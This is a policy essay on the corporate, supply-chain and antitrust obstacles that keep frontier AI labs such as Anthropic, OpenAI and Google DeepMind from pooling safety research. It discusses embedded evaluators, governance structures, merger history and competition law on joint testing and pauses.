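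Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly object to without revealing the redacted material. These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers of evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, study narrower questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

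OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is more limited. Apollo Research will have a team of six inside the company for four months and will publish two reports. Transluce, another research group, has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in one large training run, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

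OpenAI announced that assessors would receive some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code and training data, and described these projects as a first phase. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argued that the projects fall well short of Altman's promise because they are brief, limit whom the evaluators can talk to, and do not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI can often approve the outside teams' members. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the criticism. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise.

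An evaluator that works at several labs could do part of a joint team's job. METR published the results of a three-week exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 and sent somebody to OpenAI for a similar one in July, so it could reuse what it had learned about running such tests. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR worked with four labs at once. It wrote a private report for each and needed the companies' approval to publish any non-public facts. The companies could also drop out without METR announcing it.

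The labs try to stop more specific knowledge from spreading this way. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR's embedded team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The Indian Express reported that negotiators have also discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one lab from simultaneously working at another.

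Such a bar would protect trade secrets, but evaluators would face much the same restriction as the labs' own staff. A large evaluator could still place separate teams in several labs and let them share findings that each company had cleared. The companies would have to decide which safety findings their rivals may see, as they would if they lent researchers to a joint team.

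## How does control over money, chips and models block joint efforts?

A few executives at Anthropic could probably send ten researchers to a joint project without asking anyone else. A merger with OpenAI would need approval from Anthropic's board and founders, and probably new contracts with its chip suppliers. More people can refuse a larger commitment, and some of the companies with influence over OpenAI and Anthropic build competing models.

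### Who can commit a lab's assets

Google DeepMind has the simplest chain of command. It is a division of Google, which Alphabet owns, and Sundar Pichai runs both companies. He can move DeepMind's staff and chips without consulting an outside investor. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each, which gives them a little over half the votes.

xAI is almost as simple, since SpaceX owns it and Musk controls SpaceX. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped this status by May 2024.

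OpenAI and Anthropic are still public benefit corporations, and each has a second body to protect its mission. OpenAI's is the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the company's directors. The Foundation controls the company, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, but it owns only about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In April 2026, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, according to a New Yorker investigation that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quoted in *OpenAI #16*.

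The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

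So no outside investor can force either company into a joint project, or keep it out of one, by voting its shares. Investors that also supply chips or cloud services have other ways to apply pressure.

### What directors are allowed to give away

Delaware law, which governs both companies, lets directors of a public benefit corporation decide how much weight to give each interest, as Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* explained. Directors therefore don't have to put profit first, a requirement that might have kept them from giving much to a joint safety project. OpenAI's directors have even more freedom, because Delaware's attorney general made it a condition of the company's October 2025 restructuring that they consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, in decisions about safety and security.

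Anthropic has also warned investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public purpose, NDTV Profit reported. An investor who bought shares after reading this warning would have little basis to object to a modest contribution to safety research.

Shareholders who think directors struck the balance badly can still sue if they own 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), so about 22,500 shares would be enough. But Delaware law protects directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision, and reached a result that a sensible person could approve, and a joint safety fund would easily pass that test.

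Alphabet and SpaceX are ordinary corporations, but courts give their directors wide discretion too. Either company could defend a payment as good business if it makes accidents less likely. Directors' duties are therefore a poor excuse for not pooling safety resources. These duties don't push labs toward pooling either, because the public has no right to sue a public benefit corporation for doing too little.

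### Chips from competitors

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter, although revenue has been growing quickly.

Much of this money goes to competitors. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reported that Anthropic will pay Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and will pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $120.5 billion under agreements that run into 2029. The SpaceX payments reach about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. Three months at that rate would exceed half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

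These contracts make lending chips expensive. Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It has to pay for an hour of compute whether a customer or a joint safety project uses it. Anthropic also told investors that the big cloud providers might favour their own models on price or access to capacity, so it has good reason not to annoy these suppliers.

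Some suppliers are also investors and possible lenders. Zinner reported that Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares when the company went public. Google had earlier agreed to provide another $20 billion on certain conditions, and the purchase reduced that commitment to $10 billion. Broadcom, which supplies computing equipment and offers financing to help Anthropic pay for it, bought about $1 billion of shares.

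OpenAI has become less dependent on Microsoft. Microsoft lost its exclusive cloud rights in the 2025 restructuring but kept access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to Fortune (2025). An older clause would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That clause appears to have ended in April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI can now buy chips more freely, but it cannot reclaim its technology from Microsoft by declaring it has built AGI.

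There is little direct evidence that suppliers stop the labs from working together. Apart from a veto that Microsoft reportedly obtained in 2019, no supplier is publicly known to have blocked a joint safety project. Security is a real obstacle to a shared cluster, but the labs have overcome a similar one in commercial contracts with rivals. Amazon and Google already run Claude for their own cloud customers, so Anthropic's model weights sit in data centres that belong to competitors.

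Shared investors could make pooling more attractive. In the two-lab game, a contribution saves the two labs together more than it costs, so an investor with equal stakes in both would gain whenever either contributed. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also put $50 billion into OpenAI in a funding round that closed in March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported. But Amazon probably has few votes at Anthropic, whose business partners mostly hold non-voting shares, and it also earns money selling compute to labs that are racing each other.

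### Going public

Anthropic went public in November 2026 and expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, according to Zinner. The original AI Safety Fund was less than 0.01% as large. Going public gave Anthropic a much larger budget, but its share price will now react to anything that slows its growth.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of Anthropic's public benefit status. Such investors would have little power to change that status. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported that the founders' votes don't depend on how many ordinary shares they own and cannot be diluted. The founders could therefore accept a lower share price for the sake of a costly joint project. Employees with shares might object more effectively than outside investors, because they can quit.

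Anthropic has been more cautious in its promises to investors. Mowshowitz read the filing to mean that the company will host embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also noted Anthropic's view that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its AI development. This position leaves Anthropic free to fund joint research but makes it unlikely to give up much compute for it.

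OpenAI has been less eager to list. When it confidentially submitted its own draft S-1 in June, it wrote that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", without specifying which (*Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC*, 2026). In September, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 and gave concerns about AI safety as the reason, according to Fortune. This is some evidence that he sees a conflict between going public and making costly safety decisions, though a delay can have other causes, including weak demand for the shares.

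### Musk's attempt to control OpenAI

A dispute over control decided the outcome of at least one attempt to combine AI organisations. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, with Musk as a co-founder and major donor. By the summer of 2017 its leaders agreed that it needed much more money for chips than donations would provide. They discussed setting up a for-profit company but could not agree on who would run it.

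OpenAI published the emails from this dispute, and Musk's lawyers filed them in court. Musk wanted to be chief executive with a majority of the shares. He wrote that he would have control at first but that this would change quickly. In September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever replied that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Everyone involved had worried that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might become an "AGI dictator", and the two did not want to give Musk the same opportunity. Musk ended the talks and told them to leave or continue as a non-profit.

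Early in 2018, Musk endorsed a suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow". He argued that only Tesla had any hope of competing with Google. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* described two versions of his proposal: a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary and a takeover by Tesla. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever rejected both. Musk left OpenAI's board that year, after contributing $38 million.

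OpenAI's need for money started the argument, but control best explains how it ended. If only money had mattered, the founders would have had a strong reason to accept Tesla's. Instead, they took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019 (Kahn, 2019), and Mint reported that Microsoft did not get a seat on the non-profit's board. The founders were willing to take a large company's money on terms that left them in charge.

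Personal distrust also played a part. In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they had been unable to fully trust his judgement. Brockman's private notes from late 2017, which the court later unsealed, show that he wanted to get away from Musk and was also thinking about his own fortune. But distrust of Musk was largely a fear of what he would do with control, so distrust and the dispute over control overlap as explanations. The founders were not arguing about safety research, and the Tesla proposal would not have shared any with another lab.

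Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. At the trial in Oakland in spring 2026, OpenAI's lawyers denied any binding agreement to remain a pure non-profit and argued that advanced AI was too expensive to build without a commercial structure, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. The Next Web reported that testimony from Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of Musk's children, did not support his account of the founding commitments.

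On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original structure (Fortune, 2026). Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk promised to appeal. The case still produced useful records of what the founders wanted.

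### DeepMind's bid for independence

Like OpenAI's founders, DeepMind's founders resisted a powerful owner, but theirs already controlled the company. Google bought the London company in 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the founders had spent years negotiating for more autonomy. One of their ideas was to adopt a legal structure used by non-profits, because they thought a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

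The talks ended in 2021. That April, Hassabis told staff that DeepMind would not get the new structure and that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review its work.

DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all of it, paid its bills and supplied its chips. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet waived £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt that year. The founders could threaten to leave, but they could not take the company, its models or its computers with them. Control is again the best explanation, although Google's control was secure partly because nobody else was offering to fund DeepMind. An independent DeepMind would have needed a sponsor able to cover losses of that size every year.

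DeepMind's founders were trying to separate it from Alphabet, and they had no publicly known plan to combine its safety work with anyone else's. More autonomy might have let DeepMind make commitments to another lab without Alphabet's permission. But it might also have produced another company that guarded its secrets, as happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

### The merger inside Google

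In April 2023, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, a research group whose members had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Hassabis took charge of the new division, Google DeepMind. The merger combined the two groups' staff, research and access to Google's chips, more than any two separate frontier labs have pooled.

Alphabet could merge Google Brain and DeepMind without negotiating how to divide the benefits, because it owned both. Yet it had owned both since 2014 and kept them apart for nine years, during which they often competed for talent and computing power. Commercial urgency best explains the timing of the merger, since Pichai combined them only after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and Google was under pressure to catch up.

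Pichai wrote that the new division, Google DeepMind, would build more capable systems safely and responsibly. Its main early product was the Gemini family of models. A year later he moved Google's Responsible AI teams from its research organisation into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people who build the models. This pooled some safety staff, but all of them already worked for Google. Single ownership ended the argument over who would benefit, but safety teams still had to compete with product teams for the same chips.

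### The approach to Anthropic

The closest two frontier labs are known to have come to merging was during a crisis at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him to be candid. Within days, Reuters reported that the board had approached Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging OpenAI with Anthropic, but Amodei declined.

Sutskever, who was on the board, gave his account under oath in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him for the lawsuit. He remembered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Anthropic had contacted Helen Toner, another director, or the reverse. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders. He testified that he was very unhappy about the idea, that the other directors were much more supportive, and that it went no further because Anthropic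 raised practical obstacles.

He did not explain the obstacles, but several are easy to guess. Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology, while Google and Amazon had agreed to invest billions of dollars in Anthropic. Any of them might have objected to a merger that helped a competitor. Lawyers would normally need months to settle such questions, but the board had a few days.

The board was also losing practical control of the company, though it still governed it legally. Microsoft offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The Nation's *The Antitrust Lessons of the OpenAI Saga* argued that Microsoft used its control over OpenAI's infrastructure, and contracts that kept OpenAI from working with Microsoft's rivals, to gain more influence without a formal takeover. Altman was back within a week. If the board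 had agreed to merge with Anthropic on Saturday, Anthropic might have acquired an organisation with few employees left by Wednesday.

Lack of time and practical control seem more important here than personal distrust, although Sutskever's testimony is too brief to show which obstacle was decisive. Distrust explains much about relations between the two companies, and Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI, which say the problem with the company was "Sam himself". But the board had just removed Altman, so that objection was at its weakest. The board may also have cared more about replacing its chief executive than about joining the labs' safety work.

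### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI had already promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did, and to start assisting that project. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions.

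This is the most ambitious public commitment to pooling that any frontier lab has made. Taken literally, it could have committed OpenAI's staff, chips and money to helping a competitor. It also addresses the problem in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, because a lab that joins the leader no longer gives the leader a reason to cut corners.

But the charter leaves almost all the practical details to "case-by-case agreements". It doesn't specify who decides whether a rival is value-aligned, how much OpenAI would contribute or who would direct the joint work. OpenAI also judges its own position in the race. Suppose it thinks Anthropic has a 55% chance of building AGI within two years and gives itself 60%. Anthropic has passed the suggested threshold, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that the promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't ahead. If Anthropic made the same estimates in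 reverse, each lab would wait for the other to step aside.

Within about a year, OpenAI had reportedly given Microsoft the power to block a merger, the most complete way of keeping the promise. According to the New Yorker account in Mowshowitz's post, Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, made preserving the "merge-and-assist" clause his top safety demand during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled that Altman denied the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud. Altman doesn't remember this.

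Tech Brew also described the veto, but it was summarising the same investigation, so there is only one source. The account of the confrontation depends heavily on Amodei, who now runs a competitor. The veto is plausible, since an investor putting in $1 billion would not want OpenAI to hand its work to somebody else. But it may not have prevented OpenAI from helping a rival without merging, and it is unclear whether the veto survived later changes to the contract.

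OpenAI has kept the charter on its website but no longer gives this promise much prominence. Its new principles, published in April 2026, contain no commitment to step aside (Euronews, 2026). Altman (2026) wrote instead in *Our principles* that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This statement is weaker than the promise because OpenAI would not have to stop competing, but it could apply in more situations because no rival has to be ahead.

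OpenAI's view of competition has also changed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed shared safety standards but also argued that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. This is a serious objection to the old promise, because a project that absorbed the leading labs would end the race between them but leave one group in charge of the most powerful AI in the world, which OpenAI's founders feared in 2017.

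Nobody has tested OpenAI's charter promise to assist a competitor. The New Yorker suggested that the time to act on it had arguably come in June 2025, when Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", and employees of several labs have since warned that automated AI research may be close. OpenAI has announced no plan to assist a competitor under the charter. The company also promised compute to its Superalignment team, but people close to the team told the New Yorker that it got only 1% to 2% of the company's total. The charter promise has even fewer details, so rivals would be unwise to count on it.

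### Joint work without a merger

These cases mostly involve whole organisations, and they can make cooperation on safety look harder than it is. A merger decides who will own every future model and who will be in charge, and normally needs approval from directors and shareholders. Executives can usually sign a contract to test each other's models without that approval, because it doesn't change who owns the models or who is in charge.

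OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with their 2025 tests even though Microsoft, Google and Amazon each had a large interest in one of them. The second agreement that Rai described would also have left each company's ownership and unreleased models alone. The safety talks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began in 2026 appeared to be about cooperation and not a broader agreement to slow development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

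Personal hostility hasn't prevented this sort of work either, since the 2025 tests took place during a feud between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* reported that Altman rushed out ChatGPT in 2022 after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and quoted the head of a testing company calling relations between the two sides "all-out war". Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, blamed the split between the companies for a race toward ever more powerful models.

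Ownership matters more for projects between these extremes, such as a shared cluster or a safety tool that two labs train together. If OpenAI contributed its technology to a joint model, its partner would want to know whether Microsoft's rights, which last until 2032, covered the result. Anthropic would need to check what its cloud contracts allow before it let a competitor's staff use rented chips. The labs could avoid most of these questions by working on open-weight models, but they would learn less about their own models.

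## Does competition law stop labs from combining safety work?

A safety contract between two labs can break the law even if their owners and chip suppliers don't object, because governments restrict what competitors may agree to. In the United States, labs can probably share most test results and fund research together. An agreement to hold back new models is legally much riskier, but many people at the labs now want that kind of cooperation.

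### How American courts judge agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which Congress passed in 1890, bans every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without asking why the companies made them. Courts treat agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or produce less this way because such agreements almost always hurt buyers. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition, the companies can reply that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then argue that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Companies usually win these cases, but it can take years.

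Section 1 applies only to agreements. A lab that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate the law, even if it says publicly that it hopes its rivals will follow.

The penalties are heavy. Prosecutors can treat blatant violations as crimes, and individuals can face up to ten years in prison. Customers who sue can recover three times their losses. If an illegal agreement between three labs cost customers $100 million, the customers could claim $300 million and collect all of it from one lab, which could not make the other two contribute. Felstead (2026) pointed out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that state attorneys general could still sue if the federal government decided to leave the labs alone.

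### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not argue in court that it was bad for their industry.

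Safety can still count as a benefit under competition law if it improves the product. Two labs that share tests could argue that customers get more reliable models and can compare them more easily. But the usual argument for slowing down is that competition itself makes AI dangerous. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues implies this, and the labs' own employees say it. The engineers lost with a very similar argument.

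Felstead thought a court might be more lenient with AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from a lab. No court has decided the question, and a lab's lawyers would not want their client to be the test case.

### Four kinds of joint safety work

Sharing test results usually carries little antitrust risk. If OpenAI tells Google which jailbreaks got past its safeguards, neither company has promised to sell less or charge more. The risk comes from commercial information revealed along with the results. A test of an unreleased model shows roughly what a rival's next product can do and perhaps when it will go on sale, which could make it easier for the two companies to compete less. Labs can reduce the risk by leaving out prices and launch dates, or by having an outside evaluator pass on only the safety findings. Felstead (2026),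 in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggested that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025, though a wish to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well.

A joint research fund carries even less legal risk. Contributors remain free to do their own research and sell what they like, and anyone can use published results. A fund could raise competition concerns if its members agreed to do no safety research outside it, or if they kept an essential safety tool from smaller competitors, but the AI Safety Fund involves neither.

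A common release standard is harder to judge. Suppose three labs agree not to release any model that gives useful help with making a virus, as measured by an agreed test. Customers may benefit, but the labs have also decided which products can reach the market. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* warned that a company that helps set the threshold gains influence over whether a competitor's model can clear it. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), where it upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit. That company and other steel companies had packed a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit, on supposed safety grounds. Courts normally apply the rule of reason to standards, so a standard has a good chance of surviving if it rests on published evidence, gives smaller developers a say and leaves each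 lab free to ignore it. However, a standard that labs are free to ignore is less useful for safety.

An agreed delay carries the most legal risk of the four, because a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output. Felstead examined a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities pauses work on it and notifies the other labs. They then pause work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small. If they all sign one agreement, a court could condemn it per se. Separate contracts with the same auditor, which would decide when to call a pause, are easier to defend, but one lab's failed test would still delay another lab's product. Firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely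 to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove an agreement existed.

Labs could run into trouble with competition law even by agreeing to a delay that the government would welcome. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an executive order asks labs to give the US government 30 days to review new frontier models before release. Several labs might be willing to offer 90 days, but each might fear losing customers if it did so alone. If they all agreed to offer 90 days, they would be agreeing to keep their products off the market for longer.

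OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a leading rival and assist it, which raises the same difficulty. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but the charter also refers to agreements with the rival. Felstead thought such an agreement might illegally restrict output.

### Existing protections

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it lets companies that notify the authorities of a venture limit their liability to actual damages. In the earlier example, liability would fall from $300 million to $100 million. The act would suit a joint laboratory or a shared cluster of chips, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. It is also written for formal ventures, so it is of little help to a researcher who wants to call a researcher at another lab about a new jailbreak.

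Companies can also ask for an advance opinion from the Justice Department, through its business review procedure, or from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law. Just Security objected that the answer often takes months. This delay is a serious drawback when labs need to respond to an attack, but not when they are planning a permanent fund or annual cross-tests. Customers can still sue even if the opinion is favourable.

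Cybersecurity provides the closest precedent. In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC found that companies were reluctant to tell competitors about cyber threats because lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. They issued a statement that antitrust law should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help one another against them, for cybersecurity purposes. According to Just Security, the act changed the legal boundaries only slightly but made them much clearer.

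The 2015 act probably already covers some AI safety work, such as sharing details of hackers who are trying to steal model weights, but it probably doesn't cover a finding that a model can coach someone through growing a virus. The act was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has extended it only to 11 December 2026 (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend it to 2035. Banks and utilities are among those lobbying for the extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

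The Defense Production Act provides a stronger exemption, which lets competitors carry out voluntary agreements that serve national defence. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* explained that the president must initiate the agreement, and the attorney general must find that nothing less restrictive would achieve its aim. President Trump has used the exemption in his second term for munitions and nuclear energy. He seems unlikely to use it for an AI slowdown. According to Claims Journal, he dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" in September.

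### The withdrawn guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the Justice Department and the FTC had published in 2000. The guidelines explained how officials would analyse joint projects and set out "safety zones" for collaborations that they would not normally challenge. The agencies withdrew the guidelines without replacing them in the last weeks of the Biden administration, saying that they relied on outdated policies and no longer reflected the law.

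The loss of the guidelines probably matters less to the leading labs than it sounds. The main safety zone covered companies with a combined share of no more than 20% of the relevant market, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would exceed that in almost any market for frontier models. The safety zones also never covered conduct that is illegal per se. But the guidelines did give lawyers a method for assessing a proposal without asking the government.

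Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal. From February to May 2026, the FTC under Ferguson and the Justice Department held a consultation on new guidelines. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours (rules stating what officials will not treat as a violation) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, wanted more certainty about safety testing, common standards and research ventures. RAND and several other organisations also asked for guidance on AI.

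The Justice Department sounded receptive. In March, Eichelberger (2026) reported in *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, had called clear and stable guidance critical. A month later, he said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but also wanted to be sure companies did not break the rules on collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). By September, the agencies had not replaced the guidelines.

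### European law

A US exemption would not protect the labs in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit production or technical development. An agreed slowdown would fit that description closely. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, and has fined carmakers for agreeing to hold back cleaner technology.

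European law is more open to justifications than the American per se rule. Companies can defend any agreement by showing that it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes no unnecessary restrictions and leaves enough competition. Many joint research agreements are also exempt automatically, but competitors normally qualify only if their combined market share is 25% or less. The largest labs would therefore have to judge for themselves whether most joint projects are legal, and be ready to defend them. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, has similar rules.

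### Evidence that the law deters labs

The labs have been asking for clearer rules since well before Amodei's essay of September 2026. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) noted that Anthropic had called on regulators to issue guidance about which safety coordination they would permit. Just Security reported that employees of leading developers often say off the record that their lawyers' fear of antitrust law is a central reason they don't work together more. It also cited a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal departments would be unlikely to let ordinary employees cooperate much with their counterparts at other labs.

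The most specific evidence is congressional testimony by Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's director, quoted in Just Security. He said members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had "not had a conversation about how to counter it" because of antitrust concerns. He also testified that distillation had helped cut American models' lead over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

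Labs have a legal reason to cooperate on identifying distillation but not on countering it. They already share signs of suspicious accounts, which doesn't restrict anyone's sales. To counter distillation together, they might have to refuse the same customers, which could look like a group boycott, or agree to sell their best models only to trusted buyers at first, which could look like a limit on output. One lab restricting access alone may achieve little, because a copier could use a similar model from another lab.

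Meserole's account deserves some weight because members had an obvious commercial interest in stopping the copying and probably wouldn't have avoided the subject if their lawyers had been comfortable with it. But he represents companies that would benefit from looser rules. Just Security's article isn't neutral either, since its authors had drafted a similar proposal and advised the sponsors of the bill now before Congress. The article also overstated the case by claiming that American companies were not collaborating at all to stop distillation.

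The legal risk became more concrete in September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the current name of Musk's AI company) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The suit may well fail, because the Supreme Court has held that similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove an agreement. But the consumers sued within about a week of Amodei's essay, and a company has to pay lawyers even to get a weak case dismissed.

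### The dispute over a waiver

In that essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company did not think it needed a waiver to coordinate on safety with Anthropic and Google. He cited airlines as competitors that help one another with safety.

The two companies may have been talking about different things. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted labs to be able to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lehane was describing the three companies' existing talks, which seem to have been about safety cooperation more generally. Lehane is probably right that labs can compare safeguards without a waiver, and Amodei could also be right that they need one before they agree how fast to build. Miller,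 an antitrust lawyer, thought labs had more room for collective safety work than the debate suggested. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes agreements on pace as a significant antitrust risk that existing safe harbours cover only in part.

Officials were skeptical of a waiver. Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was concerned that the regulations would shut out new competitors while the exemption let established ones cooperate, the Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. His view is consistent with his vote to keep the guidelines, which explained the law but exempted no one from it.

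Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more accommodating. Two days after Ferguson spoke, he said the administration was considering updating its cybersecurity guidance to cover threats from AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern and said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, argued that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

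Some critics doubted the labs' motives. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing rules "behind an antitrust waiver". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

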